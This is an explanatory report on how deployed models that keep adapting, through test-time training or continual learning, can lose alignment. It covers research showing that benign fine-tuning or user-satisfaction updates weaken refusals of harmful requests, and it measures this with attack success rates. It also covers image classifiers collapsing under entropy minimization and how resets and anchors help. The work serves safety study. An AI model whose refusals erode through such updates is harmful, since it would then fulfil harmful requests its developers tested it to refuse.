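# Does alignment survive in models that adapt themselves after deployment?

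## What changes when a deployed model keeps learning

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts these weights using a body of data. Developers usually freeze the weights after training, then test the model and release it. If they later want a better model, they train a new version and test it before it replaces the old one. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, describes this cycle and identifies freezing as the step that people overlook. Because the weights are frozen, the model that people use is the same one that testers examined.

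A developer tests one copy of a model on one occasion with a limited set of questions, then applies the result to every later conversation. This is sound only if every copy would answer a given question the same way, apart from chance, no matter who asks or when. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) calls this property temporal and user invariance. Developers also depend on it when they monitor a model in use, because they calibrate the monitors on the released version. If a model changes with use, its test results can become outdated even though nobody decided to change it.

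*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) observes that most deployed AI systems still do not learn in use. Research on systems that do is growing quickly, and the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment. The worry is that such systems may not stay aligned. Alignment is a model's trained tendency to act as its developers and users intend, which includes refusing harmful requests. Developers instill it late in training and check it on the source model, which is the model as released and tested.

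### Three overlapping terms

Test-time adaptation means changing a deployed model using the unlabeled inputs it receives, meaning inputs that come without correct answers. It is usually done because these inputs differ from the training data. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs loses accuracy when images contain snow or sensor noise. Xiao and Snoek (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* and found that the large majority address this kind of shift, where the inputs look different but the correct label for a given input stays the same.

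Test-time training adapts a model during use by updating its weights with gradient steps, which systems often undo after each answer. In continual learning, the system keeps what it learns, and the changes accumulate over a stream of tasks or users. Tandon and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that its developer updates every hour with news from the internet.

Researchers define "test-time adaptation" differently. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) reserves the term for updates that the system reverts before its next prediction, and distinguishes it from test-time training. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats adaptation as a special case of a wider "test-time learning" and allows it to be brief or lasting. The name of a method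 is therefore a poor guide to whether its changes last beyond a single answer, and that difference matters a good deal for safety.

### The update rule

Most methods that change weights repeat one step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(x(t); θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t updates, so θ(0) is the source model, and x(t) is the input that arrives at step t. L is the loss, which is higher the worse the model does on that input by some chosen measure. For each weight, the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales the move. For example, if a weight is 0.800, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the new value is 0.780. One step can adjust every weight in the model this way, even if there are eight billion of them.

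Ordinary supervised training uses a loss that compares the model's output with a correct answer. The formula above includes no correct answer, so the designer has to build a loss from the input alone. This is easy with text, because a language model can predict each word of a prompt from the words before it. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the words that came next.

The rule changes a weight if doing so lowers L on the current input, and everything else that depends on that weight changes too. The rule has no term for refusals or any other behavior the developer tested.

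Some systems adapt without gradients. Niu and colleagues include these by defining an update more generally, as an operation that turns any "writable state" into a new one using the test inputs and outside feedback, if there is any. The operation might be a gradient step, a recalculated average or a new entry in a memory.

### Sorting adaptive systems

Three questions sort most of these systems: what changes, what signal drives the change, and whether the change lasts.

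Weights are the most obvious thing to change, though few methods change all of them. Tandon and colleagues' language model updates one type of layer in the last quarter of its network, and each updated layer is paired with a fixed one meant to preserve what the model learned before. Other methods adjust only normalization statistics, the averages and spreads that a network uses to rescale its internal signals. A system can also leave the network unchanged and write to a cache, a small store of features from past inputs that the model uses when predicting. Agents, language models set up to carry out tasks with tools, often keep a plain-text memory and retrieve notes from it into later prompts.

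Without correct answers, the system needs another signal to learn from. One is the model's own confidence, which researchers measure by entropy. A prediction split evenly between two labels has high entropy, and one that puts 99% on a single label has low entropy. Methods that minimize entropy push the model toward confident predictions. The model can also learn from next-word prediction, or from majority vote, in which it answers the same question many times and trains toward the most common answer. The signal can also come from people, for instance from whether a programmer accepts a suggested line of code.

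Niu and colleagues call the choice of training signal arguably the most consequential design decision. Entropy is easy to compute, but using it assumes that confident predictions are mostly right. Where they are wrong, training makes the model more confident in its mistakes, and in bad cases the model collapses and gives nearly the same output for every input. Training on the model's own answers has a similar weakness, because a majority vote will select a mistake that most of the answers share. User feedback is closer to the real task but harder to collect. It can also weaken refusals, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates with an imaginary coding assistant. Users who push back on a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so an assistant that updates on user satisfaction would gradually learn to refuse less, even without an attacker.

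The cleanest way to limit how long a change lasts is to reset the weights to θ(0) after every answer, so that no input can affect anyone else's result. If the system keeps its updates, θ(t) depends on every input so far and on their order, and small changes can add up to drift, a gradual departure from the source model's behavior. Designers accept this because keeping the updates can improve performance. Resets suit unrelated inputs, but in a robotics experiment that Tandon and colleagues describe, a controller that learned from its own video stream improved much more without resets.

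### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a scale based on where a system stores what it has learned. They call a system frozen if nothing carries over from one query to the next, and they distinguish three levels above that.

- **In-context (CL1).** Information builds up over the turns of one session and affects later replies, then disappears when the session ends. Any chatbot that takes account of earlier messages does this.
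- **Storage-based (CL2).** The system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, while the weights stay fixed. The memory features of chat products belong here, as do the written "skills" that some agents save for reuse.
- **Parameter-based (CL3).** Experience changes the system's own parameters, usually its weights, and the changes persist across sessions.

A single product may combine several levels. Storage and weight changes can be private to one user or shared by all, and when they are shared, one user's inputs reach everyone else. One-time fine-tuning ordered by a customer and new versions from the developer are excluded because neither is continuous or automatic.

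The lowest level of the scale includes ordinary chat history, which Niu and colleagues would not count as learning because it is part of how a language model normally runs. Test-time training is hard to place at the highest level. The project page of Pacchiardi and colleagues lists it as an example of parameter-based learning, which they define as persistent, but a system that resets after each answer keeps nothing. It is therefore worth checking separately whether learning persists, even when the weights clearly change.

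Levels also differ in how easily an operator can undo the damage. If a stored document makes a model behave badly, the operator can delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody has a reliable way to remove one bad lesson from a model's weights, so in practice the operator restores an earlier saved copy and also loses the good lessons learned since.

### What can fail, and how researchers measure it

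A model that keeps learning after deployment can become less accurate, stop refusing harmful requests, or drift away from what its users want while still being accurate and refusing harmful requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues make a related distinction between capabilities, which are what a system can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do. Accuracy is a capability, while refusals and faithfulness to users are mostly propensities. In one of their examples, training rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" conversational personality, and as a side effect the model mentioned goblins more often. Users hadn't asked for this, and tests of accuracy and refusal would probably have missed it.

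These failures need separate evidence. An experiment in which an image classifier breaks down while adapting is evidence about accuracy. It is at most a hint about the alignment of a language model, because image classifiers have no refusal behavior that adapting could erode.

The standard measure of refusal is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfills. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request nine times and fulfill it on the tenth. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) therefore collects ten answers to each of 50 harmful prompts and has another language model judge them. It reports the average ASR over those answers and ASR@10, the share of prompts for which at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

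Suppose five of the 50 prompts each draw two harmful answers and the other 45 draw none. Ten of the 500 answers are harmful, so the ASR is 2%. Five of the 50 prompts produced at least one harmful answer, so ASR@10 is 10%. The ASR would still be 2% if all ten harmful answers came from one prompt or from ten different prompts, but ASR@10 would be 2% in the first case and 20% in the second. Comparing an ASR figure with an ASR@10 figure is therefore of little use. ASR@10 is closer to the position of a persistent attacker, who needs only one success.

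### Why refusals are at risk

In safety training, developers teach a language model to refuse certain requests by adjusting the same network that holds its grammar and general knowledge. Later updates made for other purposes can therefore disrupt those refusals.

The first prominent evidence came from ordinary fine-tuning, in which customers train a finished model further on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 prohibited categories, and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5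 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly, another harmless collection, had a similar effect. Adding 250 examples of safe behavior to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

In this experiment, someone chose the data, the data came with written answers, and the training happened once, so it was not test-time adaptation. The experiment shows that the update rule can weaken refusals even when neither the data nor the person is malicious. It does not show whether a few steps on unlabeled inputs, which may be undone seconds later, have the same effect.

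Later work found that very little training is enough to weaken a model's safeguards. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, or about 25 update steps with their settings, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They used a higher learning rate than Qi and colleagues and went over the data five times, which probably explains some of the difference in results. Qi and colleagues had already found that larger learning rates tend to do more harm.

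The damage depends on which weights the update changes. With LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, the same 100 examples left the ASR at 2.4%, slightly below where it began. This protection weakened with more data, and at 5,000 examples the ASR was 44.8%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that LoRA training on grade-school mathematics substantially reduced safety, though less than training on harmful data did.

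After the 5,000-example LoRA run, the model fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests, but a developer who watched only its accuracy on two standard tests would have had no reason to suspect this. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, slipped from 68.6% to 65.3%, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, went up.

Researchers are still studying why refusals give way so easily. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes several proposals, that alignment acts mainly on the first few words of a reply, that it is stored in a sparse set of weights, and that further training lets a model revert toward what it learned in its much longer pre-training. Guo and colleagues add evidence that the underlying knowledge survives. In their damaged model, the internal signal for refusing still rose on harmful prompts, but the signal for complying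 rose higher. Copying the intact model's final-layer activity into the damaged model at the start of the reply restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. Retraining on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example run, but it took 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones.

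## Image classifiers that train on their own confidence

Much of what researchers know about how a model can damage itself in use comes from image classifiers, which give each picture a probability for every label on a fixed list. Every experiment in this section measured accuracy, not alignment. Researchers know the correct label for each test picture, so they can track an adapting model's accuracy over millions of inputs and see when it falls.

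Most of this work builds on Tent (short for "test entropy"), a method from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020). They observed that a classifier's low-entropy predictions on corrupted pictures are wrong less often than its high-entropy ones, so they trained the model to lower the entropy of its predictions while in use, expecting this to improve accuracy.

### How Tent works

Tent adjusts only the network's normalization layers. Such a layer takes an internal signal x, subtracts its mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β:

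x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

In ordinary use all four numbers keep their values from training. Tent changes them as pictures arrive in batches, 64 at a time in the ImageNet experiments:

1. Tent runs the batch through the network. At each normalization layer it discards the old μ and σ and calculates new ones from the batch.
2. The network outputs a probability p for each class, and the most probable class is its answer.
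3. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p log p, summing over the classes, and averages it over the batch. With 1,000 classes, H ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 6.9, when all classes are equally likely.
4. Tent takes one gradient step, which changes every γ and β slightly to lower the average entropy. All other weights stay fixed.

The new scales and shifts take effect with the next batch, and Tent keeps them. They make up less than 1% of the model's weights. Wang and colleagues left the rest alone because changing them could pull the model away from what it had learned in training.

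ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and sensor noise, to 50,000 photographs at five levels of severity. In the original 2020 results, Tent's error rate on this benchmark was 44.0%, the lowest then reported, while recalculating μ and σ without any gradient steps gave 49.9%. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark with ten classes, Tent cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3% at the highest severity. Recalculating μ and σ alone cut it to 17.3%, so most of that gain came from the new statistics and not from training on confidence.

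Tent also failed in an early experiment by Wang and colleagues. They used it to adapt a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and the model's error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of the model's answers were wrong before it adapted, so training it to be more confident in them mostly reinforced its mistakes.

### How a wrong answer becomes a confident one

A case with two classes shows the mechanism. Suppose a classifier sees a photograph of a dog and gives "cat" a probability of 0.60. The network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the probability depends on the gap z between the two logits: p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A probability of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.405. The entropy changes with the gap at the rate

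dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p)

which here is −0.405 × 0.60 × 0.40, or about −0.097. The rate is negative, so widening the gap lowers the entropy. One gradient step of size 1 moves z from 0.405 to 0.503 and raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.62. Further steps on the same photograph continue in the same direction:

| Steps | Probability of "cat" | Entropy | Loss against the true label, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
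| 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 2.30 |

Entropy falls by half, while the loss measured against the correct label more than doubles. Tent takes much smaller steps and adjusts scales and shifts instead of changing the gap directly, so the example shows the direction of the change but not its speed.

If the photograph had shown a cat, the numbers in the first three columns would be the same, but the steps would have helped. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) includes a short general proof that entropy in a two-class problem depends on how confident the model is and not on which class it favors, so two models that are equally confident in opposite answers have the same entropy.

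The formula also shows why the error is hard to undo. The push on z grows until p is about 0.82, then shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. When a model assigns a wrong answer a probability near 1, it gets almost no gradient from that answer, so the loss does not correct it.

Wang and colleagues knew that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the class that already leads. They expected to avoid it by adapting on whole batches, since every picture in a batch shares the same scales and shifts. Sharing makes the trivial solution harder to reach but doesn't remove it. In a batch of five cats and five dogs, labeling all ten correctly with full confidence gives an entropy of zero, but so does labeling all ten as cats with full confidence. The model can do the latter just by learning shifts that raise the "cat" logit for every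 picture.

*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) gives a bound on how strongly a batch of predictions favors one class. If the same class is the most likely one for every image in the batch, its average probability is at least e^(−H), where H is the average entropy. An average entropy of 0.1 means an average probability of at least 90% for that class. Once the whole batch favors one class, lowering the entropy further can only make the predictions favor it more strongly.

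### The conditions that cause collapse

Tent's early tests used large, shuffled batches in which every picture had the same kind of corruption. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) removed these favorable conditions one at a time in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. They used the most severe corruptions and tested three ImageNet classifiers, which differ in their normalization layers and in other ways. The table gives Tent's accuracy, with the source model's accuracy in the column headings.

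| Test condition | ResNet-50, batch norm (source: 18.0%) | ResNet-50, group norm (source: 30.6%) | Vision transformer, layer norm (source: 29.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture at a time | 0.1% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| 15 corruptions mixed together | 2.3% | 13.4% | 16.5% |
| Pictures sorted by class | 2.1% | 22.0% | 47.3% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give an accuracy of 0.1%. The first model uses batch normalization, which calculates μ and σ across all the pictures in a batch. A single picture is too little data for a good estimate. A mixture of corruptions produces an average that suits none of them, and a batch of only one class produces statistics biased toward that class. Group and layer normalization use only the values within each picture, so the rest of the batch doesn't affect them.

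Changing the normalization reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On sorted pictures, the transformer's accuracy rose on average, but it fell from 6.7% to 1.4% on one type of noise and from 26.3% to 12.0% on frost. On mixed corruptions, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2% at medium severity but lowered it from 29.9% to 16.5% at the highest severity.

Niu, Wu and colleagues recorded the size of the gradients in the group-norm model to see what happens during a collapse. Under severe noise, the gradients suddenly grew and then dropped almost to zero as the model began giving every picture the same label. Under milder noise, they stayed in a stable range. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar collapse in a smaller classifier adapted one picture at a time. A few early pictures had a very high loss, and soon afterward the model predicted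 the same class for every picture.

Niu, Wu and colleagues built a remedy called SAR, and its results are some evidence that the gradient spike causes the collapse rather than just coinciding with it. SAR skips pictures with high entropy, many of which produce large gradients. In a test on sorted pictures, this alone raised the group-norm model's accuracy from 24.6% to 31.7%. SAR also steers the weights toward regions where a bad update changes the loss very little, and adding this raised accuracy to 37.0%.

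Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Adapt in the Wild* by looking for warning signs inside the network. They averaged the internal features of pictures from many classes and passed the result to the model's final layer. An unbiased model should assign every class almost the same probability for this average, and they called any departure from that "inequity". Under severe noise, inequity grew at an increasing rate early in adaptation, before the collapse. A second measure, the correlation between features, stayed flat while accuracy was improving and then rose sharply. Both measures were already higher under severe noise before adaptation began, which suggests that the corruption itself introduces the bias.

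In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) took a model trained to spot tumors in tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to images from others. At one new hospital, about half the images showed tumors, but the model classified 85% of all images as normal before adaptation and 100% afterward, so it missed every tumor. At another hospital, where half the images were normal, adaptation improved the balance, lowering the share classified as normal from 63% to 52%.

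The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-C. The source model labeled 25.5% of pictures in heavy fog "geyser", and after adaptation it labeled 99.3% that way, though only 0.2% belonged to that class. Nielen and colleagues argue that a shift in the inputs pushes the features of different classes together, and that lowering entropy then tightens the merged group instead of separating it. Across all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised one model's average accuracy from 87.4% to 87.9%, even though accuracy fell to the level of guessing on a substantial fraction of the pairs.

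Newer models have the same weakness. Kang and Guo tested seven vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. They counted a run as a collapse if the model gave more than half of the pictures the same label. Tent collapsed on six of the seven models. In the collapsed runs with ten classes, the most common label was given to an average of 61% to 96% of the pictures, depending on the model, though only 10% belonged to that class.

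### What happens over long streams

Until 2023, most tests of these methods were short. Researchers often restarted from the source model for each type and severity of corruption, and the usual continual test ran through the 15 corruptions once, about 750,000 pictures. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which each run has 7.5 million pictures. Every picture has two corruptions, and one slowly fades as the other grows. Press and colleagues chose the severities so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would stay at roughly the same accuracy throughout: 34% on the easy level, 17% on the medium and 2% on the hard. A fall in accuracy therefore reflects the adaptation rather than harder pictures.

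They counted any method as collapsed if its accuracy fell below the source model's, which is a broader definition than this report's. The table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 with four of the methods they tested.

| Method | Short test | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
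| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |

ETA lowers entropy like Tent but skips images on which the model is unsure or repeats its usual predictions. It scored best of the four on the short test, with no sign of trouble, but did far worse than no adaptation on the medium level of CCC. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of its weights at every step to guard against collapse, but it still ended below the source model on all three levels.

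Of the eight existing methods in the comparison, six fell below the source model on at least one level of CCC with the ResNet-50. EATA, which adds a penalty for moving away from the source weights, did not fall below the source model on that network but did on a vision transformer, where it scored 38.5% on the medium level against the source model's 42.0%. The remaining method never fell below the source model. It only recalculates μ and σ for each batch, so it has no learned changes to accumulate. Press and colleagues found that resetting the model at regular intervals did better on average than all eight methods.

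On single corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 pictures, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A follow-up study, *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024), offers an explanation based on where the network places pictures in its internal feature space. At first, lowering entropy moves the test pictures closer to the training pictures, which the model can already classify. After many steps, it moves them far away, and accuracy drops.

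Later work found the same problem in methods that don't minimize entropy directly. In many of them, the model learns from the steadier pseudo-labels of a "teacher", a slow-moving average of its own past weights. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested the basic losses of two such methods on 20 consecutive passes through the ImageNet-C sequence. With the loss from CoTTA, accuracy was 27.3% on one pass but averaged 7.9% over 20, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted source model.

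In the usual setup, each update keeps 99.9% of the old teacher and mixes in 0.1% of the current model. After n updates, the original weights make up 0.999^n of the average, which is less than 1% after 5,000 updates. By then, almost all of the teacher comes from weights trained on its own earlier predictions, including the mistakes. A slower teacher delays the decline. With a teacher that kept 99.99% at each update, CoTTA did well over 20 passes but poorly over 100. Passing a test of one length is therefore weak evidence that a method will be stable on a longer one.

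### Two shortcuts and a partial remedy

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model can lower its entropy without learning anything useful. One is to inflate the logits. If the gap in the cat-and-dog example grows tenfold, from 0.405 to 4.05, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.60 to 0.98. Multiplying every logit by ten would widen the gap this much for every picture without changing any answers. The other is to drift toward predicting one dominant class. When Chen and colleagues ran Tent on snowy pictures, the logits grew rapidly and increasingly favored the same class.

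Their remedy, ZeroSiam, makes two predictions from the same features. The ordinary classifier produces one of them, p_r. For the other, p_o, the features first pass through one small extra layer, which at the start leaves them unchanged. The loss is

L = H(p_o) + D(p_o, p_r)

where D measures how far apart the two predictions are. In computing D, the update treats p_r as fixed. Shortcuts are simple enough for the extra layer to pick up quickly, so they tend to appear in p_o first. This widens the distance between the two predictions, and D then pushes p_o back. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the entropy settles above zero, which rules out the constant, fully confident answers of a collapsed model.

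ZeroSiam was tested on five image models. With all 15 corruptions mixed together, their average accuracy was 29.9% without adaptation, 14.3% with Tent and 44.2% with ZeroSiam. ZeroSiam took no longer to run than Tent. On the same test, EATA did better than ZeroSiam with one of the five models (41.3% against 39.3%), and a method called DeYO did better with another (59.4% against 57.1%). The mixed stream was only a tenth as long as a run of CCC, so these results don't show how well ZeroSiam would work over millions of pictures.

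In a harsher test, the models adapted only on pictures that the source model had misclassified. Their average accuracy on the full set fell from 29.0% to 21.7% with Tent and rose to 52.0% with ZeroSiam. Even Tent improved some models, raising one transformer's accuracy on blurred pictures from 28.4% to 42.9%. Training on a wrong answer therefore doesn't always entrench it, probably because the same scales and shifts apply to every picture, so an update on one picture can correct the answer to another.

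### Why the objective cannot reveal the failure

An operator who uses Tent on real inputs has no labels, so they can't measure accuracy. They can watch the entropy, but it falls when adaptation works and falls further when the model collapses. SAR therefore resets the model when entropy drops below a limit. Someone must set that limit in advance, and it would not catch a model that is only moderately confident in its wrong answers.

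Entropy minimization tends to increase the size of a model's weights. Press and colleagues found that on the CCC benchmark the weights grew dramatically only after accuracy had collapsed, which suggests that their growth didn't cause the collapse.

Other signals may be more useful. In 2024, Press and colleagues estimated accuracy without labels by tracking how the features of test images move during adaptation, and across 23 datasets their estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average. The mix of predicted labels can also help if the operator knows roughly what it should be. A hospital that expects tumors in half of its images would notice a model that reports none, but a screening program in which tumors are rare might not. Either way, the operator needs a signal other than the loss, because the loss had improved for the classifier that called every tissue image normal.

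## Resets and anchors for adapting classifiers

An operator can limit the damage from adaptation in two ways. An anchor keeps the adapting weights close to a trusted reference, usually the source model. A reset restores some or all of the weights to saved values. Researchers have worked on both since 2022, and most newer methods address a failure in an older one. Their experiments measured accuracy on images, not alignment.

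### A penalty for moving important weights

A classifier that adapts to corrupted pictures can lose its ability to classify clean ones. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, call this forgetting, and they designed EATA to prevent it. EATA lowers entropy as Tent does, but only on selected pictures, and it adds an anchor to the loss:

L = S(x)·H(x) + β Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i(0))²

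H(x) is the entropy of the prediction for picture x. S(x) is zero for the pictures that EATA skips, and for the rest it is larger when the prediction is more confident. The second term, the anchor, penalizes the squared difference between each adjustable scale or shift, θ_i, and its value in the source model, θ_i(0), so moving one twice as far quadruples the penalty. ω_i measures how much that scale or shift mattered for the original task, and β sets the overall strength of the anchor.

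EATA calculates each ω_i once, before adaptation begins. It runs the source model on a small set of unlabeled pictures that resemble the training data and uses the model's answers as pseudo-labels. For each picture, it finds the gradient of the classification loss with respect to each weight, then squares these gradients and averages them over the set to estimate the Fisher information. If a small change in a weight would change the loss a lot, its ω_i is large and EATA keeps the weight close to its original value. The main experiments used 2,000 pictures, though 300 gave stable results.

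Niu, Wu and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to 15 corruptions in a row without resetting it, and checked its accuracy on clean photographs along the way. After the first three corruptions, Tent's accuracy fell rapidly on both clean and corrupted photographs, eventually to 0%. EATA's accuracy on clean photographs stayed close to its starting level.

β is hard to choose. When Press and colleagues tuned it on a short stream of held-out corruptions, the best value was 100, which gives a far weaker anchor than the standard 2,000. The weaker anchor was also more accurate on the usual short test (46.7% against 41.8%), but it was less accurate on the hard level of CCC, their benchmark of much longer streams (3.8% against 8.7%). An operator who tunes an anchor on a short stream may therefore pick one that is too weak for long use.

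A stronger anchor is not always safer either. On the medium level of CCC, where EATA had already left a vision transformer scoring below its source model, raising β to 3,000 lowered the score from 38.5% to 27.8%, and raising β to 4,000 lowered the score to 16.5%. Press and colleagues do not explain this. The cause may be overshooting. Each gradient step pulls a weight back toward its source value in proportion to β, and a strong enough pull can carry the weight past that value and leave it farther away than before.

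### An averaged teacher with random restoration

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, wanted to adapt all of a network's weights, not only its scales and shifts, without losing what the source model knew. Their method, CoTTA, keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns quickly and a teacher that changes slowly. Both start as the source model. For each batch, CoTTA does the following:

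1. The teacher predicts the classes, and these predictions are also the system's answers. If the source model is unsure about a picture, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over many randomly altered copies of it, for instance with blur or shifted colors.
2. The student takes a gradient step toward the teacher's predictions.
3. The teacher, a running average of the student's weights, moves slightly toward the student.
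4. Each of the student's weights has a small chance, p, of returning to its source value.

Wang and colleagues added CoTTA's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10-C, with 15 corruptions in a row and p set to 1%. Tent's error rate was 20.7%. The averaged teacher reduced it to 18.3%, the altered copies to 17.4% and random restoration to 16.2%. In a longer test, models labeled every region of street scenes while the conditions cycled ten times through fog, night, rain and snow. Tent's score on fog fell from 69.0 in the first round to 61.8 in the last, while CoTTA's went from 70.9 to 70.8.

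That test had only 16,000 images, and CoTTA's performance did not last on the far longer CCC streams. Press and colleagues set p to 0.1% there, so each weight returned to its source value about once every 1,000 steps. A full reset every 1,000 steps worked far better in the same experiments, which suggests that scattering the restoration weakens it. The restored weights still operate alongside weights that have drifted, and the next update trains them toward a teacher that has drifted too. The teacher's weights are a slow average of the model's, so the restored values reach it only gradually.

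Later methods change the details of this design. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes one, RMT, that filters out unreliable images before they influence the teacher.

### Resetting the whole model

The most cautious reset restores the source model after every batch, but this loses most of the benefit of adapting. Niu, Wu and colleagues tested this with Tent on images with severe Gaussian noise. Tent's error rate was 71.6% when they kept its changes and 85.4% when they discarded them after each batch. Recalculating the normalization statistics without any training gave an error rate of 84.5%.

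Resetting less often requires a rule for when to reset. SAR restores the source model's scales and shifts when a moving average of entropy crosses a set limit. Niu and colleagues found that adding this rule raised a vision transformer's average accuracy on images sorted by class from 54.5% to 58.2%. The whole gain came from two of the 15 corruptions. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost.

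On a ResNet-50 with group normalization, the rule did not change the average accuracy of 37.0%, although this model also had failures. Its accuracy on pictures with elastic distortion was 9.2% with or without the rule, about half the source model's 18.7%.

Press and colleagues' method, RDumb, resets without a trigger. It adapts with ETA, which is EATA without the anchor, and restores all the adapted weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. They chose the interval by trying six values on four corruptions that the main benchmark does not use. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000, so the exact interval matters little once it is long enough.

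With a ResNet-50, RDumb scored 49.3% on the easy level of CCC, 38.9% on the medium level and 9.6% on the hard level. These scores were 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher than those of EATA, the best earlier method. The difference was larger with the vision transformer that EATA had made worse, where RDumb scored 50.2% on the medium level.

RDumb's crude schedule of resetting every 1,000 steps works mainly because ETA's accuracy peaks within about 200 steps and then declines slowly, so each cycle stays near the peak for most of its length and ends before accuracy has fallen far. An anchor resists every update, including the early ones that help. On the short test, ETA beat EATA, its anchored version, by two percentage points. RDumb can also undo a failure without detecting it, since the next reset always comes within 1,000 steps.

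Even with resets, adapting can make a classifier less accurate than leaving it alone. One of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tested, a Swin transformer, scored 8.0% on the hard level with RDumb and 9.3% with no adaptation.

### What a fixed schedule costs

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how RDumb's resets affected accuracy on the hard level of CCC. They compared accuracy over the ten batches before each reset with accuracy over the ten batches after it. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.32 percentage points, and the other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.55 points. These figures imply that the average reset lowered accuracy by about two points in the short run, so RDumb's advantage must come from preventing later decline.

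After a harmful reset, the model took 214 batches on average to return to its earlier best, about a fifth of the time until the next reset. Sójka and colleagues criticize the same sudden drops, arguing that a reliable method should perform consistently. They add that a single reset interval is unlikely to be best for every stream.

Lim and colleagues tested that second point by varying how long each corruption lasted, choosing 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches at random. They applied RDumb's resets to ROID, a newer method that keeps mixing the source weights into the adapting model. On one set of regular streams at the hard level, the resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. On the irregular version, the resets lowered accuracy slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%.

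### Resetting when predictions crowd together

The alternative that Lim and colleagues propose, adaptive and selective reset, acts when the model's predictions become concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, it averages the logits of every class over all the pictures, converts the averages into probabilities p̂, and computes

C = Σ p̂ log p̂

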